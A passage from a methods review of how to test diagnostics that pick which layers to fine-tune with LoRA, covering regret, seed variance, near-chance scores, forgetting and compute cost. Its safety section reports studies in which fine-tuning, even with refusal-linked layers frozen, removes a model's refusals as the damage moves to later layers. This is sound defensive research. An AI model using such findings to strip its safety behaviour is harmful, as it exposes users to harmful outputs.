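A raw gain is hard to judge without knowing how much a better choice could have achieved. Regret puts the result on a scale between a random choice and the best one known:

regret = (oracle − chosen) / (oracle − random mean)

A regret of 0 means the chosen set did as well as the oracle allocation, and 1 means it did no better than the average random set. Syed and colleagues give all the figures needed to calculate regret. The table shows the plans' success rates, at a matched budget, on the simulated tasks in which every kind of input had changed.

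| Model | Oracle (%) | Diagnostic (%) | Uniform LoRA (%) | Random mean (%) | Regret, diagnostic | Regret, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 73.8 | 73.4 | 62.4 | 42.8 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| π0 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 64.8 | 44.2 | −0.04 | 0.33 |
| SmolVLA | 65.7 | 64.6 | 51.4 | 35.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| DTP | 61.4 | 61.5 | 49.8 | 33.2 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Octo | 57.8 | 57.9 | 47.2 | 31.6 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

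For OpenVLA-OFT, the diagnostic's regret is 0.4 / 31.0, or about 0.01, and uniform LoRA's is 11.4 / 31.0, or 0.37. The diagnostic's figure is imprecise. If the reported standard errors are independent, the 0.4-point gap has a standard error of about 1.9 points, or 0.06 on the regret scale.

The negative value for π0 confirms that this oracle, which is based on how far the weights moved, isn't a true maximum.

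An oracle based on task scores has the opposite problem. Suppose an engineer tries 20 equally good sets of layers, and each score has a random error of 0.8 points. The best of the 20 will look about 1.5 points better than the average by chance. Choosing the oracle on validation data and scoring it on separate test data removes this bias.

Regret also depends on how bad the random sets are. Random allocation did very poorly in the robot models, so the denominator is large and every sensible plan gets a low regret. Replacing the random mean with uniform LoRA raises the diagnostic's regret on OpenVLA-OFT from 0.01 to 0.04, which is still very low. If the oracle and the random mean are within a point of each other, the ratio is mostly noise and there is little to gain from any diagnostic.

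### Seeds and calibration draws

Results vary with both the training seed and the sample of calibration inputs. A new seed changes the training run for a fixed set of layers, while a new sample can change which layers are chosen. An engineer will normally calibrate only once, so a fair test averages over several samples instead of reporting the best result. Running three seeds for each of three samples would show which source causes more variation.

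Some diagnostics need very little calibration data. For Llama-3.2-3B, Pang and colleagues compared similarity rankings from small samples with the ranking from 1,000 examples. The correlation was 0.94 with a single example and 0.999 with 100. Adaptive-LoRA's ablation scores are less stable, even with 30 inputs.

The number of seeds determines how small a gain the test can detect. Henry compared layers chosen by activity with random layers, using three seeds for each. The chosen layers scored 39.8 ± 3.5% and the random layers 40.7 ± 2.6%. If the ranges are standard deviations, the difference has a standard error of 2.5 points. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 8 points in favour of the random layers to 6 points in favour of the chosen ones. The result rules out a very large benefit, but not one several times the size of the gains most other studies report.

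If single runs have a standard deviation of one point, a test needs eight seeds per set to reduce the standard error of a difference to half a point. If the standard deviation is 0.6 points, three seeds per set are enough.

### The sampling error of a 2.2-point gain

Adaptive-LoRA's best-known result is its 59.1% average on commonsense questions, compared with 56.9% for LoRA in every layer. Zuo and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of seven tests and 500 from the eighth, or 7,500 in all. With accuracy near 58%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is

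√(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 7,500) = 0.0081

or about 0.8 points. (Giving each of the eight tests equal weight, as the reported average does, barely changes this.) The gain is therefore about 2.7 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.8 points. Luck in the choice of test questions is an unlikely explanation.

Both models answered the same questions, so a paired calculation would be better. It uses only the questions that exactly one model got right. If those make up 20% of the total, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points.

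Neither figure includes variation between training runs, and the 2.2-point gain comes from a single seed. Zuo and colleagues repeated some runs three times, but not with this model. For one of the models they repeated, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points with LoRA in every layer and 0.6 with Adaptive-LoRA. Variation of that size would raise the standard error of the gain from 0.8 to about 1.0, and the gain would still be just over two standard errors. If each method had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error would rise to 1.6 and the gain would no longer be distinguishable from zero. Three runs are too few to tell which amount of variation is more realistic, especially given the outlying PIQA score on Qwen2.5-3B.

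### Scores near chance

A small standard error is no help if the models haven't learned the test. The easiest check is to compare each score with what guessing would achieve. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, where Zuo and colleagues report a gain of 1.5 points over all eight tests, seven of the tests look like this:

| Test | Answer options | Guessing (%) | LoRA in all layers (%) | Adaptive-LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
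| PIQA | 2 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50.0 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25.0 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 25.0 | 23.2 | 25.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 25.0 | 23.4 | 24.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Average | | 33.3 | 33.4 | 35.0 |

LoRA in every layer scored the same as guessing, and Adaptive-LoRA scored slightly higher. Even if the gain is real, it is weak evidence about which layers to train in a model that can do the task.

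The eighth test, BoolQ, is harder to judge. It has yes-or-no questions, so random guessing gives 50%. But if 63% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 63%, so that score alone doesn't show learning. Evaluators can find this majority-class rate by counting the labels in the test sample.

The pattern of BoolQ scores suggests that the models may mostly be giving the more common answer. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, four methods at four ranks all scored between 62.4% and 64.0%, a range only slightly wider than the standard error of one score. Over the same 16 runs, ARC-Easy scores ranged from 52.4% to 73.8%. The half-billion-parameter model also scored 63% on BoolQ, though it was guessing on most of the other tests. Balanced accuracy would show whether both models were favoring the more common answer.

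Leaving out BoolQ raises Adaptive-LoRA's gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 2.2 to 2.5 points, so including it doesn't inflate the result in this case. The gain is smaller with BoolQ because a test that no method can improve on brings the difference closer to zero.

A score far below chance may reflect a change in the format of a model's answers as well as any loss of knowledge. After Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on maths with LoRA in every layer, it scored 18.5% on Social IQa, where guessing gives 33%. A model that had only lost knowledge would still guess right a third of the time, so this one was probably giving answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

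### New tasks and models

A rule with an adjustable threshold can fit the tasks its designers used, so to test it fairly they have to fix every setting before trying it on other tasks. Syed and colleagues set their constants on one robot benchmark, LIBERO, and kept them for a second, CALVIN. The diagnostic still did well there. On OpenVLA-OFT, its regret was 0.02, compared with 0.32 for uniform LoRA. The same region also had the highest measured cost on both benchmarks in all 25 combinations of model and type of change.

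Xu and colleagues treated each of four datasets as the new task and used the other three as references. The Layer Card checks whether the layers rank similarly on the new and old datasets. On LLaMA 2-7B, the ranking for SVAMP had a low correlation with the others, and layer placement did have a different effect on that dataset. This is only one successful warning, but the diagnostic is more useful if it can show when not to use it.

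New model families are a harder test than new datasets. *Human Interventions as Labels* specified two rules in advance, and both failed on new model families.

### Forgetting and safety

A choice of layers that barely affects the target task can still affect everything else. The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B, which Pang and colleagues trained on maths:

| Training method | Maths (%) | Commonsense (%) |
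|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| LoRA in every layer | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| LoRA in every layer, with a penalty for moving the weights (L2-SP) | 65.2 | 52.5 |
| The same, with the penalty weighted by each parameter's importance (EWC) | 65.2 | 50.9 |
| LoRA in layers chosen by similarity | 66.9 | 58.1 |

The model learned about the same amount of maths with all four methods, but the loss on commonsense ranged from 1.0 to 15.3 points. The two penalties are important baselines because an engineer worried about forgetting could use one of them without choosing layers. Here, choosing layers prevented more forgetting than either penalty did. The original model also scored well above chance on commonsense, so it had ability to lose, unlike Llama-3-8B, which scored only 32.0% on the same tests before training.

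Safety behaviour needs a separate test, because fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning damaged the internal structure behind refusal most in the middle-to-late layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal mainly in the MLPs and in blocks near the middle of the network. Several studies also found that adapters work well in the middle layers, so a set of layers that is good for the task may be a bad one for safety.

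According to *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), freezing the layers linked to refusal is effective at preserving a model's baseline safety but limits how well the model can adapt. Freezing them may not preserve safety when the training data is deliberately harmful.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested on six models whether a diagnostic could identify which layers to freeze to preserve refusal. The researchers fine-tuned each model on harmful examples, then copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one to find the depth at which refusal returned. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 15. They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning. With a hundred harmful examples, refusal still fell to nearly zero in all six models, and in Llama-3.1-8B the depth at which it could be restored moved to layers 27 and 28, above the frozen layers. With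 fewer harmful examples, freezing helped in four of the six models.

The same experiments show why a probe can't replace testing the model's behaviour. After the harmful fine-tuning, a linear probe could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though the model had largely stopped refusing.

For every set of layers, including the full set, the engineer measures how often the model refuses harmful requests before and after training, and how often it refuses harmless requests that sound similar. The second measurement is needed because a model that refuses everything would do perfectly on the first. With 300 harmful requests and a refusal rate near 95%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a test of this size will detect a large drop in refusals but may miss a small one.

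### Counting the diagnostic's cost

The time a diagnostic takes comes out of whatever the smaller set saves:

net saving = time for all layers − time for chosen layers − time for the diagnostic

For Llama-3.2-3B, Pang and colleagues report that training took 1.7 hours with LoRA in every layer and 1.2 hours with LoRA in only the selected layers. The similarity measurement took 2.8 seconds, a tiny fraction of the half hour saved. The robot diagnostic took 90 seconds, which added 7.5% to the training time.

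That 90 seconds leaves out some preparation. Syed and colleagues first stored reference activations from a pool of 5,000 observations and measured how sensitive the model's loss was to each region. This preparation is needed only once per model, so it matters much less to someone who adapts the same model at fifty sites than to someone who adapts it once. The total should also include labelling examples for a probe, trying several thresholds and running trial fine-tunes.

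### How the main studies compare

The table shows which parts of the protocol six of the main studies carried out.

| Study | Random sets | Matched budget | Training seeds | Oracle | Held-out tasks or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | Yes | Yes, within 5% | Five | Yes | A second benchmark and a physical robot |
| Zuo and colleagues | For perplexity, and in one small accuracy test | Against random sets, but not against full depth | One for the main results, three for some other models | No | Tasks and model families beyond those that suggested the method |
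| Pang and colleagues | Yes, on four models | Same number of layers as the random sets | No variation given in the main results | Single layers only | No, the analysis and the tests share models and tasks |
| Xu and colleagues | On GPT-2 only | Same number of layers | No variation given in the main results | No | Yes, new datasets |
| Henry | Yes | Yes | Three | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Two halves of equal size | One per plan | No | New tasks, same model |

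Only the robot study covers every column, and it chooses among three to six regions with different functions. The oracle is the column most often missing from the language-model studies. Without it, we can't tell whether a diagnostic that beats random sets by a point achieved nearly all of the available gain or only a small part of it.

### When to stop

The full protocol makes sense for someone who is publishing a diagnostic or will use one many times. Someone training a single model can usually stop much earlier.

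If LoRA in every layer fits the available time and memory, and the model keeps the abilities that matter, there is no reason to choose layers. If time or memory is the problem, the next thing to try is training only the last few layers or the upper half, which reduces compute by design. An engineer who can accept the resulting score can stop there.

If neither is good enough, a direct sweep over blocks is often a better use of compute than a diagnostic. Dividing a 36-layer model into nine blocks of four and training each block separately takes 504 units per example, about a quarter of the compute needed to train all 36 layers one at a time. With 1,000 examples and one epoch, the sweep takes 23% as much compute as the earlier main run of 10,000 examples and three epochs. It directly measures the gain from training and can also record forgetting. Its main weaknesses are that it can't find a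 good set of scattered layers, and that short trials favour layers that learn quickly.

If results vary no more between blocks than between repeated runs of one block, the choice of block matters too little to pursue, and the best choice is the block that takes the least compute to train. If the results differ clearly between blocks, the engineer can train the block with the best result.

A diagnostic is the better choice when the model is too large for a block sweep, or when many tasks each need a different set of layers. An ablation sweep takes about 3.7% of the main run's compute, and a block sweep takes as much as six ablation sweeps. If the result of one block sweep holds for more than six tasks, it takes less compute than repeating the ablation sweep for each task.

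Anyone testing a diagnostic should decide in advance the smallest gain worth having, such as one point over the best simple rule. Once the confidence interval for the gain lies entirely below that threshold, further tuning isn't worth the compute.
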